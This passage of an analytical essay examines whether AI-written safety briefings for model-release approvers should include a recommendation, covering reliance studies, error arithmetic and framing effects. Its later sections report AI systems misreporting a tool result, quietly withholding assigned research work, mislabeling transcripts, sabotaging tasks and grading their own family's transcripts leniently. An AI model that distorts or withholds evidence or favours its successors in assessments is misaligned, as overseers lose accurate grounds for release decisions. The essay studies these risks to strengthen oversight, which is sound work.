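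Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recorded whether people opened the evidence. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, such as one that windmills never produce as much energy as it takes to build them. For each claim, an AI said whether it was true or false and how certain it was, and participants could click to open two documents of evidence. The AI was right about half the claims. Participants could either use its verdict or ask for more research, much as an approver can ask for more tests.

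Participants could tell the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones fairly well, but they still used 36% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% of the correct ones. Everyone saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it.

In this experiment, 83% of participants who saw only a verdict and a level of certainty opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation. The explanations did not make people accept more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the documents were short and most people still read some of them. With a long briefing based on hundreds of pages, a convincing explanation could lead people to skip much more of the reading.

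Warren and colleagues also left out the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess which documents were reliable, sometimes treating statistics as a sign of a trustworthy source. Approvers could make the same mistake with a briefing full of precise percentages from a badly designed test.

Evidence can also fail to reveal a problem when the AI organizes it around the wrong question. In another part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, which people helped to answer, and then combine the answers. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The person answering them had no verdict to follow, but could not have noticed the problem from those questions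 either. The method's final answer was wrong in every case of possible deception.

### Why the results disagree

Neither the DeepMind experiment nor the trauma experiment found a significant difference in overall accuracy between evidence alone and evidence plus a verdict. Evidence did better than no help in one experiment, and recommendations did better than no help in the other, so these results don't necessarily conflict. In the trauma experiment, the odds of a right decision were 1.44 times as high with recommendations as with information alone, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14, which is consistent with both no benefit and a doubling of the odds.

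Sample size explains part of the disagreement. There were nine pilots in each group, and 34 clinicians in the whole trauma analysis. Experiments this small can easily miss a real difference or exaggerate one they find. The DeepMind experiment was larger, but its researchers compared many displays, and some of the differences were barely statistically significant.

**Expertise** also matters, but not in a simple way. The tutors followed the AI less than other people did, whether it was right or wrong. But without the AI they were no more accurate than the others, so their independence did not help them much overall. The clinicians were experts, but they had a lot of room to improve because the researchers had chosen difficult cases. Without AI, they were right only about 56% of the time on yes-or-no questions. DeepMind's practised raters had less room to improve, and the fullest display made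 them worse.

A person's job title may matter less than whether that person or the AI is better at the particular task. An approver could be better than the AI at judging what the company should risk but worse at reading a statistical analysis. A recommendation combines both kinds of judgment, so it could help with one and harm the other.

The experiments also differed in when people saw the verdict. The fact-checkers and tutors saw it as soon as they saw the question, so it could shape how they read everything else. The clinicians saw a recommendation only after hearing the whole case, when most had already chosen an answer. They had in effect made a provisional decision, and in other experiments doing so made people less likely to follow bad advice. The trauma results therefore support showing an approver a recommendation after the evidence much more than opening a briefing with "Proceed".

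**The AI's accuracy** was about 38% on the questions in Xu and colleagues' experiment, 50% in Warren and colleagues' experiment, about 60% on DeepMind's difficult sentences, 75% for the clinicians, 80% for the tutors and 100% in the experiment with meals. The same tendency to follow a verdict causes more mistakes when more of the verdicts are wrong, so a display that fails with a weak AI could succeed with a better one. Today's leading models are much stronger than those in these experiments and would make fewer mistakes on most of the same questions, which strengthens the case for showing their verdicts, unless people also check them less.

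Having the AI say when it is unsure might not solve this. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to how often it was right. But when GPT-5-mini judged whether an AI was behaving deceptively, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Judging deception is closer to a safety assessment than checking facts about lakes or strawberries is, and a newer model might have the same weakness. A company would have to test the AI's confidence on safety questions before printing it beside a recommendation.

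### The decision that nobody has tested

As in the experiments on timing, participants in these experiments worked through many short cases with little at stake. They worked alone, and each question had an answer that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. None of the experiments involved a rare, high-stakes decision by a senior person or a committee reading a long briefing.

It is hard to predict how these differences would change the results. An approver with three days can check far more than a clinician with 30 seconds, which should reduce the harm from a wrong recommendation. But a long briefing gives the approver more reason to skip to the end. Participants also had no reason to want a particular verdict, unlike an approver under commercial pressure.

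Jain and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's evidence got 75% of the difficult sentences right individually, and that taking a majority vote of several people raised this to 85%. Those people had voted without talking to each other. The members of a real committee discuss the case and may all have read the same recommendation, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. A company could keep some of the advantage of a majority vote by collecting each member's view before the meeting.

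An experiment on real approvers would be possible, but finding enough of them would be difficult. Researchers could give them old cases, or invented ones like Larch, and include a mistaken recommendation in half of the briefings. Suppose that 30% would release an unsafe model after reading the evidence alone, and 60% after also reading a mistaken recommendation to proceed. If each approver judged one case, researchers would need about 40 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this very large difference. The leading developers probably do not have 80 approvers between them, so researchers would have to include board members, safety staff and regulators, or ask each person to judge several cases.

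## How accurate the AI must be for its recommendation to help

Simple arithmetic can show what an experiment on real approvers would have to measure. Suppose every AI model is either safe or unsafe, and the approver either releases or halts it. The numbers below are invented, except those credited to a study.

### Following the AI most of the time

Start with the unsafe models. Let *m* be the share of them that the AI misses, meaning that it recommends release. Let *h* be the share that the approver would release after reading the evidence alone. An approver who receives a recommendation follows it a share *w* of the time, whatever it says, and otherwise decides from the evidence as before. The false-approval rate is then

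*wm* + (1 − *w*)*h*

The first part covers the times when the approver follows the AI and the AI has missed the danger, and the second covers the times when the approver decides alone and misses it. The total always lies between *m* and *h*, so blindly following the recommendation reduces false approvals only if *m* is smaller than *h*. Following it more often makes the benefit or harm larger but doesn't change which of the two it is.

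Suppose that *m* is 10%, *h* is 20% and *w* is 80%. The approver releases 20% of unsafe models with evidence only and 12% with a recommendation (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%). If the AI is also wrong about 10% of safe models and the approver about 20%, false halts fall from 20% to 12%.

This supports including the recommendation, but the AI alone would make each type of error only 10% of the time, so an approver who overrules it at random makes the results worse.

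The approver adds more by judging separately. If the approver makes a provisional decision without seeing the AI's recommendation, and either can halt the model, an unsafe model gets through only if both miss it, which happens 10% × 20% = 2% of the time. But false halts rise to 28%, because a safe model gets through only if both clear it, which happens 90% × 80% = 72% of the time.

### When one error costs more than the other

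If 5 models in every 100 are unsafe, the three procedures lead to these errors:

| Procedure | False-approval rate | False-halt rate | Errors per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 20% | 20% | 1 false approval, 19 false halts |
| Recommendation | 12% | 12% | 0.6 false approvals, 11.4 false halts |
| Either can halt | 2% | 28% | 0.1 false approvals, 26.6 false halts |

Compared with having the AI recommend a decision, letting either party halt prevents 0.5 false approvals per 100 models but causes 15.2 more false halts. It is therefore better only if a false approval is more than about 30 times as bad as a false halt (15.2 / 0.5). It is better than letting the AI decide alone only if a false approval is more than about 43 times as bad.

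*K* could be below 30 even though OpenAI's framework covers very large harms, because most unsafe models would probably not cause a disaster on that scale. Suppose a false halt costs $1 billion, and releasing an unsafe model might cause $200 billion in damage. Two sensible people could easily disagree about whether the chance of that damage is one in ten or one in five. At one in ten, *K* is 20 and the recommendation is better, while at one in five, *K* is 40 and letting either party halt is better.

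The answer also depends on how rare unsafe models are. If 1 in 100 is unsafe, false halts matter much more because nearly every model is safe, and *K* has to exceed about 158. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes the same point about diagnosis. If all mistakes count equally, letting either the doctor or the AI raise the alarm can work well for common diseases, while requiring both to agree can work better for rare ones.

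A second approver would avoid many of the false halts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, another person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. With the numbers above, and a second approver as good as the first, both error rates would be 7.2%. Letting either the first approver or the AI halt would then be better only if *K* were above about 76.

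Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 decisions that people had already made in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, which a company with a few releases a year could probably manage. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with advice, but it did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

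### An accurate AI that misses the unsafe models

Now suppose the AI misses 40% of unsafe models but is still wrong about only 10% of safe ones. With the recommendation, the false-approval rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%, compared with 20% when the briefing gives only the evidence.

The AI's overall accuracy hardly shows this. Among 100 models, it correctly judges 3 of the 5 unsafe ones and 85.5 of the 95 safe ones, so it is right 88.5% of the time. The earlier AI, which missed only 10% of unsafe models, was right 90% of the time. An approver working from evidence is right only 80% of the time, so a company comparing overall accuracy would conclude that its approver should listen to the AI. An AI that called every model safe would do even better by this measure, because it would be right 95% of the time.

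Even then, the recommendation reduces false halts from 20% to 12%, so it benefits the company overall if a false approval is less than about 9.5 times as bad as a false halt. But a company that considers false approvals much worse than false halts needs to know how often the AI is right about unsafe models in particular.

### Approvers who can tell good advice from bad

We have assumed so far that the approver follows good and bad recommendations equally often. Real people usually follow good recommendations a little more often than bad ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Depending on what else the screen showed, they agreed with 68% to 77% of the right advice and 56% to 65% of the wrong advice. They were right 62% to 67% of the time, so they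 would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

The calculation can allow for this. Let *g* be the gain in the approver's accuracy when the AI is right, and *d* the loss when it is wrong, both compared with reading the evidence alone. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, the average change is *ag* − (1 − *a*)*d*. The recommendation helps if this is positive, which means that the AI's accuracy must be higher than

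*d* / (*g* + *d*)

In the earlier example of over-reliance, a mistaken recommendation raised the share of approvers who released an unsafe Larch from 30% to 60%, so *d* is 30 points. Suppose a correct recommendation to halt reduced the share from 30% to 10%, so *g* is 20 points. The break-even accuracy is then 30 / (20 + 30), or 60%, so the AI has to be right about more than 60% of unsafe models for its recommendation to help.

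In the special case where an approver follows every recommendation, the AI helps only if it is more accurate than the approver. An approver who is right 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points of accuracy this way and lose at most 80, and breaks even if the AI is also right 80% of the time.

With more selective approvers, the AI can be less accurate and still help. In the studies that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For an approver who is right 80% of the time, those rates would make *g* 6.8 points and *d* 16 points, and the break-even would be 70%. The break-even would rise from 47% for an approver who is right 60% of the time to 84% for one who is right 90% of the time, so a company with a better approver needs a more accurate AI.

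In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, adding reasoning and a verdict to the evidence raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, the addition helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 73% of the time. The AI was less accurate than that on the difficult sentences in the experiment but more accurate on the full set, although the gain and loss may be different for easy sentences. An approver has the same problem if the AI judges ordinary models well but does badly on the borderline ones that need a decision.

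### Do people improve on a good AI?

The break-even formula compares a recommendation with the evidence alone. Most researchers have instead asked whether people and AI do better together than either does separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. For decisions between fixed options, which release decisions resemble, the shortfall was 0.27 standard deviations.

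How well people and the AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment, for example, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same experiment, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

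An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only small samples by hand. Still, the pattern matches the earlier one, and the two analyses share almost no studies.

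These results support giving approvers some help from AI, but not necessarily a recommendation. They compare people who had AI help with people who had none, and the pooled averages don't separate AI that gave evidence from AI that gave a verdict. The averages also count all mistakes equally, so a procedure that wrongly halted many actions to prevent one disaster would score badly.

Campagner and colleagues worked out what it takes for a person using AI to be right more often than the person or the AI alone. If the person never rejects an answer on which both agree, the AI must be wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it, and the person must have been wrong in more than half of the cases where they switch to the AI's answer.

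In the first calculation, the approver and the AI would disagree on 26% of models, with the AI right on 18% and the approver right on the other 8%. An approver who overruled the AI at random in these disagreements would therefore be right only 31% of the time, below the 50% that Campagner and colleagues require.

In tests on seven sets of medical decisions, clinicians with AI beat both clinicians alone and AI alone in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. In one of those four, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time on their own, the AI 80%, and the two together 77%. The radiologists overruled the AI 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases.

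An approver might better judge when to overrule the AI by looking at how confident it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a rule in which the approver follows the AI only when its confidence is above the point at which it becomes more accurate than the approver. Under this rule, an AI whose confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one whose confidence doesn't. But confidence may not help when the approver and the AI disagree, which is when the approver would want to use it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), when teams of experienced trivia players disagreed with their AI teammates, the AI's confidence was almost no help in telling who was right.

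### When the AI and the approver make the same mistakes

The 2% false-approval rate holds only if the approver and the AI make unrelated mistakes. This is unlikely if the approver learns about the model from the AI's briefing, because if the AI misreads the test results, both its summary and its recommendation can be wrong.

Suppose the approver still misses 20% of unsafe models overall, but misses 70% of those the AI misses. When either can halt, the false-approval rate is then 10% × 70% = 7%. This is 5 percentage points better than the recommendation, rather than 10, so *K* has to be above about 61 rather than 30. In the worst case, the approver misses everything the AI misses, and *K* has to be above 152.

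An approver may also be too reassured when the AI agrees. With the earlier numbers, a model that the approver has cleared from the evidence alone has a 1 in 77 chance of being unsafe. If an AI whose errors are unrelated to the approver's also clears it, the chance falls to 1 in 685. But if the AI's recommendation only repeats what the approver has already read in the AI's summary, the chance is still 1 in 77. An approver who mistakes this for an independent second opinion will underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine.

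Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake "correlation neglect" and show that it can make an informative AI harmful. In their theory, the effect depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the person has very little of it, even a weak AI helps. If the person has a moderate amount, a weak AI makes decisions worse, but a strong one can still improve them. If the person has most of it, either the person or the AI should decide alone. Their theory covers estimates of a quantity rather than yes-or-no decisions, but an AI-written briefing with a recommendation seems close to the last case unless the approver has read something besides the briefing.

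Mishra and colleagues found that people made a similar mistake with the used cars. Some participants saw the AI's separate judgments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. When the two judgments agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 37.5% to 25%. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its judgments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more.

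By contrast, an AI is especially useful if it tends to be right where the approver is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can then use the AI's predictions in a way that is guaranteed to help. A company choosing an AI to write its briefings should therefore look at which mistakes the AI makes as well as how many.

People can improve on an AI's accuracy even if what they find hard differs only partly from what the AI finds hard. In another part of Jain and colleagues' study, the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest by majority vote. Together they were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people also saw the AI's evidence, the figure rose to 91.3%. This worked because the sentences that were hard for the AI were slightly less hard for people. A company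 could similarly send the cases in which the AI is least confident to more reviewers, though no company would want an AI to release models by itself whenever its confidence was high.

### The numbers nobody has measured

As far as public documents show, nobody has measured *m* or *h* for release decisions, *g* or *d* for approvers, or how often the AI and the approver miss the same unsafe model. Most of the closest evidence comes from novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices.

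The share of models that are unsafe is also unknown, and it depends on what counts as unsafe. *K* depends on estimates of the damage, which could improve, and on the value judgment about acceptable risk, which no test can settle.

If 5% of a company's models are unsafe, it would take about 200 models to produce ten unsafe ones, so testing the AI on deliberately unsafe models is a quicker way to estimate *m*. An AI that misses 40% of unsafe models would have less than a 5% chance of catching at least nine out of ten such models, while one that misses 10% would have a 74% chance. This would be a useful first check, although a sabotaged model may be easier to catch than one that went wrong by accident.

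Researchers would need many more unsafe models to find out whether the approver catches the ones the AI misses. If the AI misses 10% of unsafe models, they would need about 100 to get ten on which to test the approver.

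## Whether leaving out the verdict removes the AI's influence

The calculations above treated an evidence-only briefing as neutral, with a fixed chance *h* that the approver would release an unsafe model after reading it. But the AI still chooses which results to include, their order and their wording, and those choices can change *h*. Defenders of recommendations therefore argue that leaving out the verdict only hides the AI's influence. An approver who reads "Proceed" at least knows which way the AI leans and can argue with it.

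### The same results, told two ways

Here are two more briefings on Larch. Both use the facts of the original evidence-only version, and neither rates the risk or recommends anything.

> Larch scored 58% on 200 network-intrusion tasks, below the company's danger threshold of 60%. The misuse filter stopped 97% of 2,000 harmful requests. Outside attackers spent 300 hours on the filter and found only two reliable ways around it, and engineers have already closed one. In 99.6% of 1,000 simulated office tasks, Larch did not secretly switch off an activity log, compared with 99.9% for the previous model. In 78% of runs, its reasoning did not mention that the task might be a test, though it could behave differently in real use. Larch's true success rate on the intrusion tasks could plausibly be from 51% to 65%. Testers tried one set of tools, and better tools might raise the score.

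> One reliable way around Larch's misuse filter is still open. Outside attackers took just 300 hours to find it and a second one, which engineers have since closed. The filter also let through 60 of 2,000 harmful requests. In 4 of 1,000 simulated office tasks, Larch switched off an activity log without telling the user, four times as often as the previous model. In 22% of runs, it wrote that the task might be a test, so it could behave differently in real use. Its true success rate on network-intrusion tasks could be as high as 65%, well above the danger threshold of 60%, or as low as 51%. It scored 58% on 200 tasks with the only tools testers tried, and better tools might raise this.

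The first briefing begins with the best result and leaves the reader to work out that one route around the filter is still open, while the second begins with that route. Both would pass a fact-check, but an approver in a hurry could easily release Larch after reading the first and hold it after reading the second.

A careful reader can undo some of this, for instance by turning 99.6% back into 4 cases in 1,000. Omissions are harder to catch. If the AI had left out the runs in which Larch suspected a test, a reader could not have noticed the gap from either briefing.

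A weakness in the defenders' argument is that adding "Proceed" to the first briefing would show which way the author leans without removing the slant, and would also give the approver a recommendation in the same direction. Stating the verdict helps only if it makes the approver read the evidence more suspiciously. DeepMind's fact-checkers don't seem to have become suspicious enough, since wrong verdicts with reasoning misled them even when they could see the evidence.

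### How much do wording and order matter?

*Framing Matters* (2026) describes a framing effect as a change in presentation that alters people's judgment while the facts stay the same. In the classic example, people choose differently when told that a program will save 200 lives than when told that 400 people will die, although the outcomes are identical. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 1998 review of such experiments that found the effect to be robust but moderate in size.

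People who read more may be less swayed by wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) also tested students, who could open cards with extra information before they decided. The gain and loss wordings produced a 19-point difference among students who opened at most one card, but no clear difference among those who opened more. However, the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful and harder to sway anyway. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from that of the topic.

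Knowing the subject may not protect an approver from the influence of an AI's wording. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgments about whether claims were true. An AI had reworded some of the claims to sound, for example, emotional or authoritative. The rewording had no reliable effect on how often people accepted true claims, but it did affect how often they accepted false ones, though this result was only just statistically significant. The rewording mattered only for people who knew the topic well.

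*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that on two topics, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, people who saw a favorably worded statement started out more supportive. The wording had no significant effect on how much they later changed their minds. This is a little more encouraging, but two people who start with different levels of support and shift by the same amount still end up with different views. Order had a similar effect on Wang and colleagues' shoppers.

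An AI that openly takes a side seems to have more influence than one that doesn't. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. When the chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, significantly more than the 31% who did so with a balanced chatbot. When the chatbot reinforced their views, 33% changed their opinion. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds just by thinking about the topic. Still, it suggests that leaving out the verdict removes a good part of an AI's influence, but not all.

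### AI summaries can change the tone by accident

A briefing can have a slant that nobody intended. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four AI models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. Another model classed each original and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the class changed in 21.86% of cases.

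Complete reversals were rare. The most worrying change for an approver is from negative to neutral, which happened in 9% to 13% of the interview summaries, depending on the model. In about 6% of all summaries, the model gave clearly more weight to the beginning of the text than to the middle. A summary of a test record could therefore both soften a serious problem on page 200 and give it too little weight.

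Alessa and colleagues measured the summaries but did not test whether they changed anyone's decision. The models were small or old by today's standards, so current ones may do this less often.

Having a person check the draft may not remove the slant. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions. An AI then wrote a paragraph for them, based on a score from 0 to 100, a few bullet points or a paragraph of their own, and they were asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. Even when the AI had seen only the score and had to invent the reasons, they edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs. A staff member checking an AI's account of thousands of test results would have a much harder job than these people, who were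 checking statements of their own opinions.

AI-written recommendations are also sensitive to wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven AI models the same probabilities, worded as gains or as losses, and asked for advice on high-stakes decisions. The advice changed category in 32.41% of 6,644 comparisons. Models rarely switched between yes and no. The most common change was from uncertain with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. An AI that bases its recommendation on a slanted summary may therefore recommend the decision the summary favors.

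Letting the AI look up more information does not reliably remove the effect of wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* also let models open information cards, and the gap between the gain and loss wordings fell within 10 percentage points in only 6 of 18 comparisons. Standardizing the input worked much better. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, putting the probabilities into a common form reduced changes in the advice from 34.20% to 6.68%.

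A company could take many of these choices away from the AI by fixing the form of the briefing in advance. For Larch, it could require a list of every planned test in a set order, starting with any on which Larch did worse than the previous model, with each result given as a count. To stop the AI from favoring the start of a long record, the company could have it summarize the beginning, middle and end separately at about equal length, a method that Alessa and colleagues found effective. The company can't anticipate everything, so the form would still need a space for surprises, and the AI would decide what goes in it.

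### When the AI has a stake in the result

An accidental slant could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. An AI that assesses itself, its successor or a closely related model might consistently make that model look safer than it is, either because the AI has aims of its own or because the company trained both models the same way and they share blind spots.

AI developers already have models help test themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, discloses that staff used the model extensively to debug the software used to test it, analyze results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tools that measure it, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

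Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims, and it had found no evidence of such aims. The second reason is somewhat circular, because Anthropic may have relied partly on tests that the model had helped to repair.

Leaving out the recommendation doesn't help if an AI has altered a test or its results, because even an honest, neutral summary will then mislead the approver. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats this as a near-term concern, since models widely used inside AI companies may have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence about their successors' safety. The policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once models do much of the risk analysis.

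AI systems have already distorted or withheld evidence in minor ways. In one of Anthropic's tests, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic studied the model's internal workings and concluded that it had already worked out 491 itself and probably had not intended to deceive anyone, though signals associated with deception appeared just after it gave the answer. The surprising result in a safety test is often the one that matters, and an AI that replaced it with the expected result would mislead the approver whether or not the briefing included a recommendation.

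An AI can also leave part of its work undone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing kinds but not to invent new ones, and Anthropic discovered this only three days later, when it reviewed the notebook by hand. Claude may have had a respectable reason to hold back, as thezvi suggests, but anyone who relied on a summary in the meantime would have thought the search was more thorough than it was. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models went further and deliberately mislabeled transcripts to influence later outcomes.

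Such behavior seems uncommon so far. In a test Anthropic designed to elicit sabotage, Opus 4.6 never sabotaged its work, while the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time. Anthropic also reran 9,000 past programming requests from its staff with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. However, the setup of the first test was rather contrived, and the model may have detected that it was a test.

### Do models favor their own work?

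Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to rate its own work too highly. Early studies found that models often preferred their own answers, but a good model may do so because its answers are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model that always beats a much weaker rival could correctly choose itself every time and still look biased. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a reference score of that answer's real quality. If the judge gives itself 8 and the reference score is 6, the bias is 2 points.

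Some bias remains even with more careful methods. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had AI judges mark answers against specific criteria, which should leave less room for favoritism. The study measures bias as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating self-preference. On programming tasks, the ratio reached 1.88 for answers that the judges recognized as their own. On programming and medical tasks, the bias grew with the length of the answer, possibly because long answers are harder to judge. This could be a problem for safety assessments, which are very long.

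Anthropic has tested its own models for this, because it uses Claude models to grade records of other Claude models' behavior. The test works as follows:

1. A different AI model carries out a set of tasks and sometimes does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user.
2. A Claude model scores each record for safety from 0 to 10. Staff tell it either that Claude produced the record or that another company's model did.
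3. The difference between the average scores under the two labels shows how much the grader favors Claude.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when they thought they were grading Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were also more lenient, but by less than 0.2 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, reports that an earlier version of that model had a bias of less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Progress was uneven, since Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favoritism in three of the test's four variants.

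A bias of 0.2 points would rarely change a decision. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the company halted every model below a fixed score, about 2% of decisions would change. But these would all be borderline cases, the ones that most need an approver.

The test also measures only how a grader reacts to a label. It doesn't show whether Claude would go easier on a model whose style it recognized. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites earlier research in which models that were better at recognizing their own output also favored it more. Swapping labels also can't reveal whether the grader and the model share the same standards. When Opus 4.6 graded how well Mythos Preview followed Anthropic's principles, Anthropic noted that a model might score well just because it reasons the same way as its grader.

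On the other hand, Claude models have criticized assessments of related models. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of its assessment of Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview pointed out that staff had prepared the assessment under time pressure, that some questions remained open, and that there was less evidence from use inside the company than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed. This is a good sign, but Mythos Preview was reviewing a draft, and an AI that had to write the assessment might not volunteer the same faults. Outsiders also can't tell which faults the review missed.

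### A reassuring headline above worse results

A company can slant a report without any help from AI. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how Anthropic reported on two versions of one model. It compares their system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula did not test the models itself.

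Simula found that several safety results had worsened. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but in Simula's view it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

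The card's summary shows how mild wording can obscure a decline. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's resistance to attacks as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It adds that the scores on coding and computer-use tests fall between the two, so Mythos 5 did worse than one of them on those tests. The summary also highlights the best result so far on an outside company's prompt-injection test. A hurried reader would probably remember only that result, which can be true even if the model became worse on other tests.

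Simula's reading is a judgment about emphasis, and Anthropic might reasonably disagree. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some respects. An AI that learned to write briefings from documents like these could pick up the same habits even if it had no stake in the decision.

Opponents of recommendations can say that, in this example, a reassuring conclusion at the top discouraged people from noticing the bad results underneath. Defenders can reply that Simula had a conclusion to compare with those results, and that an evidence-only report with the same soft wording would have been harder to criticize.

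### What a stated verdict gives a biased author and an auditor

Including a recommendation probably gives a biased AI more power over any one decision, because the AI can simply write "Proceed." Without a recommendation, it has to rely on the approver drawing the intended conclusion from a slanted account, and the approver may notice the open route around Larch's filter and decide to wait.

A stated verdict gives auditors a single claim to check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR again found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its verdict of "very low" risk, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. If Anthropic had published only a list of results, METR would first have had to work out what the company thought they showed.

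Simple mistakes are also easier to find than misplaced emphasis. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the card had "very low". Anyone could find that error by comparing a few words, but readers might never notice that a summary's emphasis didn't match 300 pages of results.

Auditors can check for bias most efficiently by comparing many verdicts. They could adapt Anthropic's test by giving the AI the results of borderline models, labeled as either its own successor's or a competitor's, and counting how often it recommends release. If it recommends release in 50% of cases with a competitor's label and 70% with its successor's, auditors would need about 93 cases with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI could work through that many quickly. Auditors could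 run the same test on evidence-only briefings, but they would then have to judge the tone and completeness of 186 texts rather than just count verdicts. They could also give the same results to AI systems from different developers and investigate any differences in their verdicts.

These are real advantages, but most of them don't require the approver to see a recommendation. METR reviewed a risk rating, and Anthropic's correction also concerned a rating, which a briefing can include without a recommendation. The company could also have the AI write a recommendation that only auditors see, as it could to track the AI's accuracy. Auditors would then have a verdict to check, and the AI's bias wouldn't reach the approver directly through it.

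A rating is useful to an auditor only if its meaning is clear. thezvi complains that Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium", and would lean toward calling the misalignment risk "medium" where Anthropic calls it "low". Without definitions, nobody can tell how much of that disagreement is about the facts.

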